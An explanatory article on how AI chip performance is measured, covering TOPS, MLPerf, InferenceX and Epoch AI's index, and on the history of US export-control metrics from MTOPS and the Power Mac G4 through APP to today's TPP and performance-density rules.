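Laptop makers advertise neural processing units (NPUs) in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually counting 8-bit integer operations. Intel marketed its 2024 Core Ultra 200V laptop chips as offering "up to 120 platform TOPS". That total adds 48 from the NPU, 67 from the graphics unit and 5 from the processor cores, but few programs use all three at once. The three also share one memory, with a bandwidth of about 137 GB/s.

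An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4 GB, so this laptop can generate at most 34 tokens a second. That takes about half a trillion operations a second, roughly 1 percent of the NPU's rating. Doubling the TOPS would let the laptop process a long prompt or an image faster, but wouldn't speed up text generation.

Chipmakers often quote TOPS at different precisions. The RTX 5090's advertised 3,352 TOPS is 70 times the laptop NPU's 48. At 8 bits and without counting skipped zeros, the card reaches 838 TOPS, 17 times the NPU's figure. Memory bandwidth matters more for generating text, and the card has 13 times as much as the laptop.

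### MLPerf

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members. Its tests fix a model and set requirements for accuracy and response time. Companies tune their own systems and submit results for review.

Reviewers check MLPerf results, but much of the measured performance depends on software tuning. In the MLPerf Inference v6.0 round, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, ran one model, DeepSeek-R1, 2.7 times as fast as in NVIDIA's first submission six months earlier. The Decoder reports that the whole gain came from software, on the same hardware. That gain is larger than the 2.5-fold difference in rated 8-bit arithmetic speed between the GB300 and the H100. Companies also choose which tests to enter, and only NVIDIA submitted results for all the new models and scenarios in that round. A missing result may mean that a chip is slow, or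 only that its maker didn't put engineers' time into the test.

MLPerf Client, first released in December 2024, is the MLPerf benchmark for PCs. It runs small language models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on the computer's own graphics card or NPU, and reports the time to the first token and the tokens per second after that. Owners notice both, so the test is a much better guide than TOPS. But its models have to fit on ordinary laptops, so it can't show the advantage of a card with 32 GB of memory over one with 12 GB.

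MLPerf Endpoints, whose version 1.0 came out in November 2026, tests whole AI services. It sends requests to a web address, so it can test a rented cloud service the same way as a company's own rack. It repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests and plots total output against speed per user. MLCommons draws the results as steps instead of a smooth curve because a line between two measured points can suggest performance that nobody reached.

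Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) shows how much the number of requests matters, using two results for Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's successor to the GB300 rack:

| Requests at once | Tokens/s in total | Tokens/s per user | 90 percent of users got a first token within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

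The total rises 61-fold, and the second row tends to appear in headlines. Nexithon Technologies prefers "goodput", which counts only the requests that meet every target for response time. As a server takes on more requests, its throughput can keep rising while its goodput falls.

A fixed speed per user makes comparisons fairer but doesn't settle them. NVIDIA (2026) compared the two racks on Kimi K3, a large open model, with at least 50 tokens a second for each user:

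| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens/s per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens/s in total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power (kW) | 100.9 | 60 |
| Tokens/s per kW | 410 | 37 |

NVIDIA concludes that the newer rack delivers more than ten times as much per kilowatt. But the Vera Rubin run was almost exactly at the 50-token limit, while the GB300 run, which handled only one request per GPU, was 12 percent above it. A GB300 run with a few more users might also have met the limit and scored better. The newer system is far ahead, but the exact multiple depends on which runs NVIDIA chose to submit.

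The Endpoints tasks also show why memory has become so important for AI agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools and reading the results. In the test's coding and office tasks, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. For the 32-billion-parameter model described above, a KV cache for 200,000 tokens would take 52 GB, more than the RTX 5090's memory.

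### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis runs a rival benchmark itself instead of collecting results from manufacturers. It launched the benchmark, now called InferenceX, as InferenceMAX in October 2025. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) argues that chips improve once a year but the software for them improves every day. The tests ran every night at first, but according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, there are now too many combinations of chip, model and software, so tests run again only when something changes. The recipe and log for every result are public.

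InferenceX reports energy per token and cost per million tokens as well as speed. Chips can rank differently on cost than on speed. When the benchmark launched, NVIDIA's B200 was much faster than AMD's MI355X, but the MI355X was competitive on cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*.

Most speed tests used to send unrelated requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) calls this an inaccurate picture of how people now use AI. The paper's new test, which became part of InferenceX in August, replays recorded sessions of coding agents, including the pauses between steps and the times when one agent starts several others. In these sessions, a server can find more than 95 percent of the context it needs in a KV cache from earlier steps, so it doesn't have to process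 that context again. This removes much of the work that high FLOP/s would speed up.

AgentX keeps the lengths and timing of the recorded sessions but fills them with made-up text, and it makes the model write a set number of tokens. It measures how fast a system produces text, not whether an agent finished its task. NVIDIA also maintains the program that sends the requests. The code is open, so a bias would be hard to hide, but it is still odd for a chip maker with a large stake in the results to maintain it.

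Developers of serving software have already made more than 70 changes using AgentX to measure their effect. Benchmarks have always attracted such tuning, as SPEC found with matrix300. Quilici and colleagues say most of the changes will also speed up real services, which is plausible because the test uses standard software releases and sessions from real work.

One experiment in Nexithon Technologies' article suggests how large such gains can be. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, served 512 coding sessions from one server with eight B300 chips. When they added fast shared storage for the KV cache, output per GPU rose 3.7-fold, though the chips' FLOP/s stayed the same. Output rose because the server had been spending 60 percent of its prompt processing on context it had already processed. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an incentive to pick a favorable case.

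This is of little use to the owner of a gaming PC. InferenceX's listed chips include a professional workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, but no GeForce card. Artificial Analysis, another testing firm, says in *Testing inference at all system scales* that its tests of consumer-grade desktop systems are coming in late 2026.

Some researchers no longer use a single ranking. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College London, maps cost, speed and accuracy for each kind of work. It also measures how long the GPU is idle while an agent waits for a tool to run on the CPU.

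### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Adding up the computing power of millions of chips requires one number per chip. Epoch AI used to rely on FLOP/s for this. On November 9, 2026, it published the Inference Performance Index, which is based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch AI made the change because inference (running a trained model) can speed up much more than FLOP/s figures suggest (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

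The index estimates how much agent work each chip could handle and compares it with NVIDIA's GB300:

index = modeled inference capacity of the chip ÷ modeled inference capacity of a GB300

Nexithon Technologies reports Epoch's estimates as ratios, which convert to these scores:

| Chip | Inference Performance Index | 8-bit FLOP/s relative to a GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, in a rack of 72 | 1 | 1 |
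| B300, in a server of 8 | 0.53 | about 1 |
| H100 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The systems in the first two rows use the same silicon, but 72 chips in the rack can exchange data at full speed, compared with eight in the server. Splitting a model across more chips leaves each with fewer weights to store and read, but the chips then have to swap results at every layer, so splitting only helps if the links are fast.

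An earlier Epoch model, described in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), makes such an estimate from a chip's arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth and delay of the network. For a given cost per token, it searches for the combination of batch size and way of splitting the language model across chips that generates text fastest for each user.

Memory size explains a lot of the 25-fold gap between the H100 and the GB300, which has only 2.5 times the arithmetic and about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 GB at 4 bits. A server of eight H100s holds only 640 GB, so the model needs two servers, which leaves each of the sixteen chips 30 GB for users' KV caches. In a rack of 72 GB300s, with 288 GB each, every chip has about 277 GB left, nine times as much, and the GB300's memory and links are also faster.

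Measured results also support this. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its gap to the GB300 on Epoch's index should be smaller than 25. The two tests presumably used different models and speed targets. When an older chip can barely hold the model or reach the target speed, a small change in the model or target can double the ratio, so the 25 is best read as "well over ten".

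### Why agent capacity grew faster than computing capacity

Epoch combined the index with its estimates of chip sales. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the agent-running capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The main cause is the arrival of newer chips, which count for far more on the index than in FLOP/s. A toy example with two kinds of chip reproduces both figures. Take a fleet of 100 H100s and 25 GB300s, and add 104 GB300s during the year. Counting an H100 as 1:

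| | Start of year | End of year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing (a GB300 counts as 2.5) | 162.5 | 422.5 | 2.6× |
| Agent capacity (a GB300 counts as 25) | 725 | 3,325 | 4.6× |

The chip counts in this example are only illustrative, because the real fleet also includes Google's chips, AMD's and several other NVIDIA models. But the example shows why Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow. If adding only GB300s increased this fleet's computing capacity another 2.6-fold, its agent capacity would grow only 3.0-fold, because GB300s already provide nearly all of its agent capacity. Another jump would require another chip that is much better at this work than its FLOP/s would indicate, and NVIDIA's results for Vera Rubin suggest that it is such a chip.

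Nexithon Technologies also attributes the gap to serving software. That seems doubtful, since an index built from hardware specifications and a fixed workload wouldn't reflect better software. If software sped up real services by close to the 2.7-fold gain in MLPerf, actual capacity grew by much more than 4.6 times.

The index also depends on the workload Epoch chose. With a small model and short conversations, memory size would matter less and the H100 would score well above 0.04. For training, where chips process huge batches and reuse each weight many times, FLOP/s is still a reasonable measure. An H100 could therefore be worth 40 percent of a GB300 for training a model but 4 percent for running agents.

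## When did the law count a personal computer as a supercomputer?

Strictly speaking, the law never counted a personal computer as a supercomputer. The US government removed the word "supercomputer" from its export rules in January 1996, more than three years before Apple announced the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999. But the G4 exceeded a limit for "high performance computers". Until January 22, 2000, exporters had to notify the government before selling a G4 to a civilian buyer in about 50 countries, including Russia, China and India. They needed a license to sell one to a military buyer there.

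### Why states controlled fast computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a common list of controlled goods, but each member decides for itself which exports to license.

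McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, list the military uses that worried American officials, among them weapons design, encryption and battlefield command. A country that has already tested nuclear weapons can replace some further tests with simulations, which also makes its progress easier to hide.

A computer's speed was only loosely related to the danger it posed, though. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests as well as a computer. Engineers used a Cray supercomputer with about a third of the G4's export rating to design the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter.

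### How CTP worked

That rating was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like peak FLOP/s, it was calculated from a chip's specifications, not measured in a test. Unlike peak FLOP/s, it gave less weight to operations on short numbers and to additional arithmetic units.

To calculate it, an exporter first took the number of operations each arithmetic unit could do per second and multiplied it by a factor for word length:

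L = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted fully and a 32-bit one as two thirds. The exporter then added the processors' results, counting the largest in full and the others at 75 percent. Processors linked by a slow connection instead of shared memory could count for less.

For the 450 MHz G4, the calculation works out as follows:

| Unit | Million operations/s | Word-length factor | MTOPS | Amount counted |
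|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector unit, 32-bit additions | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Vector unit, 32-bit multiplications | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Ordinary unit, 64-bit additions | 450 | 1 | 450 | 337.5 |
| Ordinary unit, 64-bit multiplications | 450 | 1 | 450 | 337.5 |
| Total | | | | 2,775 |

This reconstruction exactly matches the rating in TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* The rating is proportional to the clock rate, so the 400 MHz model comes to about 2,470 MTOPS and the 500 MHz model to about 3,080. Without the vector unit, whose 32-bit arithmetic made the G4 good at image editing, the 450 MHz chip would have scored under 800, far below the 2,000 MTOPS at which controls began.

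### The country tiers and their limits

In 1992 the Commerce Department drew the line for a high performance computer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised this to 1,500. Then Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) divided the world into four tiers. (The Bureau was the part of the Commerce Department that wrote and ran these controls.)

- Tier 1 was made up of close allies such as Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, which could buy computers of any speed.
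- Tier 2 included most of Latin America, South Korea, Southeast Asia and South Africa.
- Tier 3 included China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the Middle East, where officials saw a risk that buyers would use the machines for weapons.
- Tier 4 was Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which could buy almost nothing.

The table gives the highest rating, in MTOPS, at which an exporter could ship a computer without an individual license, according to the rules in the Federal Register. The last column gives the rating above which an exporter had to notify the government before shipping a computer to Tier 3.

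| In force from | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers | Notice needed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 22, 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 (from 1998) |
| August 3, 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| January 23, 2000 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| March 10, 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| August 14, 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
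| October 13, 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
| January 19, 2001 | no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 | 12,500, rising to 85,000 by March 20 |
| March 3, 2002 | no limit | 190,000 | 190,000 | – |

Nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs in Tier 3 needed a license throughout.

The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 15 months, while desktop processors doubled in speed about every 20 months. The limits rose faster because officials considered what a buyer could assemble from several processors. The October rule, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000), stopped treating civilian and military buyers differently. The distinction had rested on a belief that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or build than four-processor ones, which was no longer true. Three months later, *Implementation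 of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2001) justified the jump to 85,000 partly by citing clusters, groups of ordinary PCs that work together as one machine. The final increase (Federal Register, 2002) reportedly followed from the rating of a popular server design with 32 Intel Itanium processors.

Few personal computers came near most of these limits. A fast Pentium III was rated at about 1,300 MTOPS in mid-1999, and most new desktops in 2004 were between 6,000 and 12,000. Only the 2,000 MTOPS limit was low enough to apply to a new home computer.

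### The Power Mac G4

Apple used the legal classification to market the G4. Low End Mac's *Seybold 1999* (1999), written on the day of the launch, describes a television advertisement in which a tank drives behind the computer. A voice-over calls the G4 the first personal computer "classified as a weapon by the federal government" and adds that some nations can't buy it.

Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) had set out the limits in force that day four weeks earlier. For a G4, they worked like this:

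| Buyer | August 31, 1999 to January 22, 2000 | From January 23, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | No individual license | No individual license |
| Tier 3, civilian | Notice to the government, and a license if an agency objected | No notice |
| Tier 3, military | License | No individual license |
| Tier 3, nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs | License | License |
| Tier 4 | License, normally refused | License, normally refused |

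So the G4 was not banned in Tier 3. A school in Moscow could buy one if the exporter submitted a form and no agency objected within ten days. Tier 4 countries couldn't buy the G4, but that was also true of other new PCs.

Export paperwork was still a nuisance. Less than a week after the launch, Dyson (1999), in *Apple G4*, shared a letter from a Russian Apple dealer saying that Apple was trying to get a license for the "3rd category" of countries. The law also required the Commerce Department to check what happened to each computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to Tier 3. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) reported nearly 700 such exports in a year, 473 of them to China, and just over 240 on-site checks. A popular home computer above that limit could have multiplied the number of checks required.

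Calling the G4 a weapon was also wrong. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that could also have military value. The State Department runs a separate list for weapons, and the G4 was never on it. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* incorrectly says that the government classified the G4 as a munition.

Popular accounts also often misstate the limit. Low End Mac gave it as one gigaflop, and Pessimists Archive repeats the figure, but the rules set limits in MTOPS and contained no one-gigaflop limit. A G4 would have reached 2,000 MTOPS at about 324 MHz, and at that speed its 32-bit peak is 2.6 gigaflops. The mistake may come from Apple's claim at the launch that the chip sustained more than one gigaflop.

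Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* correctly dates the higher export limit to January 2000 but gives it as 6.5 gigaflops. The limit was 6,500 MTOPS, which for a G4 means a peak of about 8.4 gigaflops. TechJunkie uses the right unit but says the limit rose directly from 2,000 to 28,000 MTOPS in January. It didn't reach 28,000 until October.

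The government decided to relax the limits before the G4 came out. President Clinton announced the new limits on July 1, 1999, and reported to Congress on July 26. A 1997 law then made him wait 180 days before the notice level could rise, and the Bureau set the military limit to change on the same date. Arms Control Today's *Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* (2000) confirms that the change took effect on January 23, 2000. The G4 stayed on the list of controlled computers for another seven weeks, until a rule in the Federal Register (2000) raised the list's threshold from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS on March 10.

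In July 2000 Apple released a Power Mac with two 500 MHz G4 chips, which by the same arithmetic rates about 5,800 MTOPS, just under the new limit of 6,500. If the limit had been raised to only 5,000, this computer would have exceeded it, and Apple could have repeated the claim in its tank advertisement.

### The PlayStation 2

In April 2000, a month after Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale in Japan, news agencies reported that the Japanese trade ministry had also placed the console under export control because its image processing could help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than ¥50,000 worth of such goods out of the country needed a permit. The console cost ¥39,800, so a tourist needed a permit to take home more than one.

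Under the American formula, the console's ten multiply-add units, running at 300 MHz on 32-bit numbers, rate between 3,000 and 3,500 MTOPS, depending on how you group them. That is more than any G4 on sale in 1999 except perhaps the fastest. But by the time the console reached American shops in October 2000, controls there began at 6,500 MTOPS.

In the August 1999 rule, the Bureau had already called computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. A games console that sells by the million is a clear example.

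### Was there a security case for each increase?

Congress had reasons to distrust the increases. In October 1995 Clinton announced the reform that created the tiers. The number of individual supercomputer licenses then fell by almost 90 percent, according to a senator's statement at a 1998 Senate hearing. American computers also reached military sites that should not have had them. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules, and a military research institute in Changsha, China, got a computer made by Sun Microsystems.

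Congress responded in November 1997 with the law that required advance notice, checks after delivery, and a report from the president before the notice level could rise. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe this law as partly a response to the Cox Committee, which investigated transfers of technology to China, but the House didn't create that committee until 1998.

The president's reports had to cover the foreign availability of computers at the new level, their military uses and the effect on national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the administration's reasoning twice. It found that officials had based the increases on the computers' availability and had not clearly stated which security interests were at stake at each level of performance. No law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

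The government's own figures support the GAO. In 1996 the Bureau wrote that computers at or above 10,000 MTOPS had "a significant number of strategic applications". Less than five years later, a military buyer in Tier 3 could get a 12,500 MTOPS computer without an individual license. The table below compares the civilian limit with ratings that McLoughlin and Fergusson took from studies by Stanford researchers.

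| Military use | Rating of suitable computers (MTOPS) | Tier 3 civilian limit passed this in |
|---|---|---|
| Strike aircraft design | 4,000–6,000 | January 1996 |
| Modeling turbulence around aircraft | 15,500–17,500 | March 2000 |
| Nuclear blast simulation | 10,457–21,125 | October 2000 |
| Automatic target recognition | 24,000 and up | October 2000 |
| 3D modeling for nuclear weapons | 46,000–76,000 | January 2001 |
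| Processing signals from towed sonar arrays | 120,000 and up | March 2002 |

By 2002 the limit had passed the starting level of every use on the list. The uses were no less dangerous than before, but foreign governments could now get the computing elsewhere more easily.

That was industry's argument. Companies said that foreign firms would make any sale that Americans couldn't, and that the lost profits would have paid for research that also benefited the US military. In October 1999 Reinsch, the official in charge of the controls, likewise defended the changes to Congress as a response to rapid technical progress (*High Performance Computer Export Policy*, 1999). Clusters strengthened the argument, because a buyer could import a hundred PCs, each below the limit, and connect them into a machine far above it.

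Industry had a stronger argument about clusters than about the financial harm from export controls. In 2004 the United States sold China $780 million worth of computers and parts, about 3 percent of its computer exports. License applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China came to only $35 million in the 2004 fiscal year. The limits were already high by then, so these figures don't show what the stricter rules of the 1990s had cost the industry, but they make it hard to believe that the remaining controls threatened it.

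The GAO and the administration both had a point, because they were addressing different questions. The GAO asked whether it would matter if China or Russia had a faster computer, and the administration mostly answered that it couldn't stop them from getting one. If that was true, a thorough security assessment would not have changed the decision, but Congress would have learned from it what the country was giving up, which was the purpose of the reports.

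The checks after delivery also worked badly. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. He also said that China had denied access to some advanced machines.

Between December 2000 and April 2001, the GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, all recommended getting rid of MTOPS. The GAO objected that the measure left out memory speed and the connections between processors, which greatly affect what a computer can do. Supporters replied that a flawed measure was better than none. In January 2001 Clinton wanted to end the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1997 law prevented him. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

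### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace CTP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), as the Bureau of Export Administration was by then called, put the change into American rules on April 24, 2006. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is much simpler:

APP = 64-bit operations per cycle × clock rate × weight

A computer's Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) includes only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. To calculate it, multiply each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor or 0.3 if it is not, then add the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

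"Vector processor" here means only the kind of chip in a Cray supercomputer, with registers that each hold at least 64 numbers of 64 bits. The G4's vector unit holds four 32-bit numbers in a register, so it doesn't qualify, and neither do the vector units in current PC processors.

The Bureau had two complaints about CTP. First, it counted the units for fast arithmetic on short numbers that cheap processors such as the G4 had gained, which overstated the processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Second, it rated a group of ordinary processors as equal to a specially built vector machine, although the vector machine usually got much closer to its peak on the programs that mattered to the military. The weights roughly correct for this second problem, based on tests and observed differences in efficiency. In effect, the government was estimating sustained performance by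 applying a fixed discount to peak performance.

Officials had also considered including memory bandwidth or the speed of connections between processors, or counting processors instead. They rejected these options because the terms were hard to define or the calculation would have required confidential data from manufacturers. APP can be calculated from a data sheet, but it doesn't account for memory, so one of the GAO's main objections to MTOPS also applies to APP.

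The first limit was 0.75 WT. A computer with ordinary processors reached it at a peak of 2.5 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, and one with vector processors reached it at a third of that speed. The Bureau chose this level partly because China already had clusters of ordinary processors on the TOP500 list. The limit later rose to 1.5, 3, 8, 12.5, 16, 29 and then 70 WT, the figure in use in 2024.

A much lower limit applied to countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The old limit was 6 MTOPS, roughly the rating of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor. The Bureau converted this to 0.00001 WT, and a Power Mac G4 reaches 27 times that.

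### How a gaming card scores

The RTX 5090 has two 64-bit units in each of its 170 blocks, and each does two operations per cycle. At the boost clock:

170 × 2 × 2 × 2.407 billion = 1.64 trillion FLOP/s

1.64 × 0.3 = 0.49 WT

That is 0.7 percent of the 70 WT limit, so a computer would need 143 of these cards to exceed it. The card would even have been under the original 2006 limit. Treating the card as a vector processor would triple its score to 1.5 WT, still only 2 percent of the 70 WT limit.

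| Machine | 32-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 64-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Mac G4, 450 MHz (1999) | 0.0036 | 0.0009 | 0.00027 |
| GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 0.346 | 0 | 0 |
| Ryzen 9 9950X (2024) | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) | 104.8 | 1.64 | 0.49 |

The Ryzen, a desktop processor, has a higher APP than the RTX 5090. APP has understated the performance of graphics cards almost from the start. NVIDIA released the 8800 GTX seven months after the rule took effect, and its APP is zero because the card has no 64-bit units.

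This is mostly reasonable for the original purpose. Simulations of nuclear weapons and airflow usually need 64-bit numbers, so gaming cards are poorly suited to them. But programmers can combine many low-precision operations to get a result with 64-bit accuracy, and APP doesn't account for that.

APP fails as a measure of AI performance. NVIDIA's B300, one of the most powerful AI chips of 2025, has an APP of only 0.38 WT. AMD's best chip of the same year scores about 24 WT, although it is nowhere near 60 times as good at AI work. In 2006 the Bureau said that arithmetic on short numbers inflated the measure and should be removed from it. AI models now run almost entirely on such numbers, so the American rules for AI chips use a different measure, Total Processing Performance.

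## How do current chip rules separate gaming cards from data-centre chips?

American export rules for AI chips depend on a chip's performance and whether it is marketed for data centres. They measure performance as Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An exporter can need a full license to send China a data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600, but needs none for a gaming card below 4,800. Gaming cards above 4,800 still face lighter rules than data-centre chips. For example, the RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, a third more than NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 that needs a full license.

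### The first test and its speed limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting AI chips on October 7, 2022. At first, a chip needed a license for China only if its operations per second (in trillions) times their bit length reached 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s in total. Officials evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100, which does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 × 16 = 4,992) and has links that carry exactly 600 GB/s.

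Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that keep exchanging results, so it made sense to limit link speed. The link-speed limit also kept gaming cards out of the rule. The RTX 4090, which went on sale five days after the rule came out, scores 5,285, more than the A100, but it exchanges data with the rest of the PC at only about 64 GB/s.

NVIDIA then made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China, by slowing the links between chips to 400 GB/s without reducing the speed of AI arithmetic. These chips were legal to export, but CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's view that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That is plausible, because a well-written training program sends results while the chips work on the next calculation, so training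 slows by less than the links do. In October 2023 the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the limit on link speed with a measure of performance density.

### TPP and performance density

The present test uses two formulas:

TPP = trillion operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in mm²

An exporter calculates TPP for every number format the chip supports and takes the highest result. For the RTX 5090, 419 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 838 trillion at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits all give about 6,704. The ordinary 32-bit lanes give half that. Operations skipped because they involve zeros don't count, so NVIDIA's advertised 3,352 trillion, which includes them, doesn't affect the score. Chips on the same circuit board are counted together, so a maker can't get under the limit by splitting one big chip into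 several small ones.

TPP is also a far more sensible way to rank AI hardware than APP, which puts the RTX 5090, a gaming card, above NVIDIA's B300. The B300's TPP is about eight times that of the RTX 5090.

According to CSET, regulators added the second formula because a buyer could train a large model on many chips that each stayed below 4,800 TPP. Officials probably wanted to lower the limit to 1,600, but that would have also covered gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips. Density separates old chips from new ones. NVIDIA's V100 from 2017 and its L4 from 2023 have nearly the same TPP, 2,000 and 1,940, but the V100 uses 815 mm² of silicon and up to 300 watts, while the L4 uses 294 mm² and 72 watts. Their densities are 2.5 and 6.6, so exporting the L4 to China requires a full license and exporting the V100 requires none.

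The 2023 thresholds for shipments to China are:

| Sold for | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 4,800 or more | Any | Full license, normally refused |
| Data centres | 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Full license, normally refused |
| Data centres | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited license |
| Data centres | 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited license |
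| Other uses | 4,800 or more | Any | Expedited license |
| Other uses | Under 4,800 | Any | None |

A chip with a performance density of 5.92 reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 811 mm², which is close to the largest chip that factories can print in one piece. Officials may or may not have chosen 5.92 for this reason, but the density limit covers small chips that would have crossed 4,800 if their makers had built them at full size.

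### Worked scores

The table applies the formulas to seven NVIDIA products. The rates come from NVIDIA's specifications, except the RTX 4090D's, which is calculated from its 14,592 lanes and 2.52 GHz clock.

| Chip | Sold for | 8-bit operations (trillion/s) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Requirement for China under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Data centres | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Full license |
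| H100 | Data centres | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Full license |
| H20 | Data centres | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 660.6 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Expedited license |
| RTX 4090D | Games | 588.4 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | None |
| RTX 5090 | Games | 838 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | Expedited license |
| RTX 5070 | Games | 247 | 1,976 | 263 | 7.5 | None |

The H100 row is for the fastest version. The one that plugs into a standard server slot scores about 12,100.

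NVIDIA made the RTX 4090D for China by switching off 11 percent of the RTX 4090's lanes, which put it 2 percent under the limit. The next-generation RTX 5090D launched with all 21,760 lanes of the RTX 5090 and the same 32-bit peak, but with its matrix units slowed by 29 percent, which gives it a TPP of 4,750. The limit reduced ordinary graphics performance very little for Chinese gamers and reduced AI performance more for people running models on their own cards, which is roughly what the rule's drafters would have wanted.

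The limits worked less well for the H20, another chip for China. It uses the same silicon as the H100 with 85 percent of the AI arithmetic switched off, which puts it just under two of the limits, 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density. But its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The H20 should therefore generate text for one user about a fifth faster than the H100, which has nearly seven times its TPP. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, needed a license.

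### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The 2023 rules separate gaming cards from data-centre chips by whether the maker "designed or marketed" the product for use in data centres, not by a numerical threshold. CSET explains that officials and lawyers judge this from features that only a data centre needs, such as a socket for fast links, and from public material such as press releases and data sheets. Link speed therefore still matters, but as evidence of a chip's intended use.

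How a chip is marketed can matter more than its performance figures. The RTX 5070 has a TPP of 1,976 and a performance density of 7.5. It needs no license as a gaming card, but it would need a full license if NVIDIA marketed the same chip for data centres.

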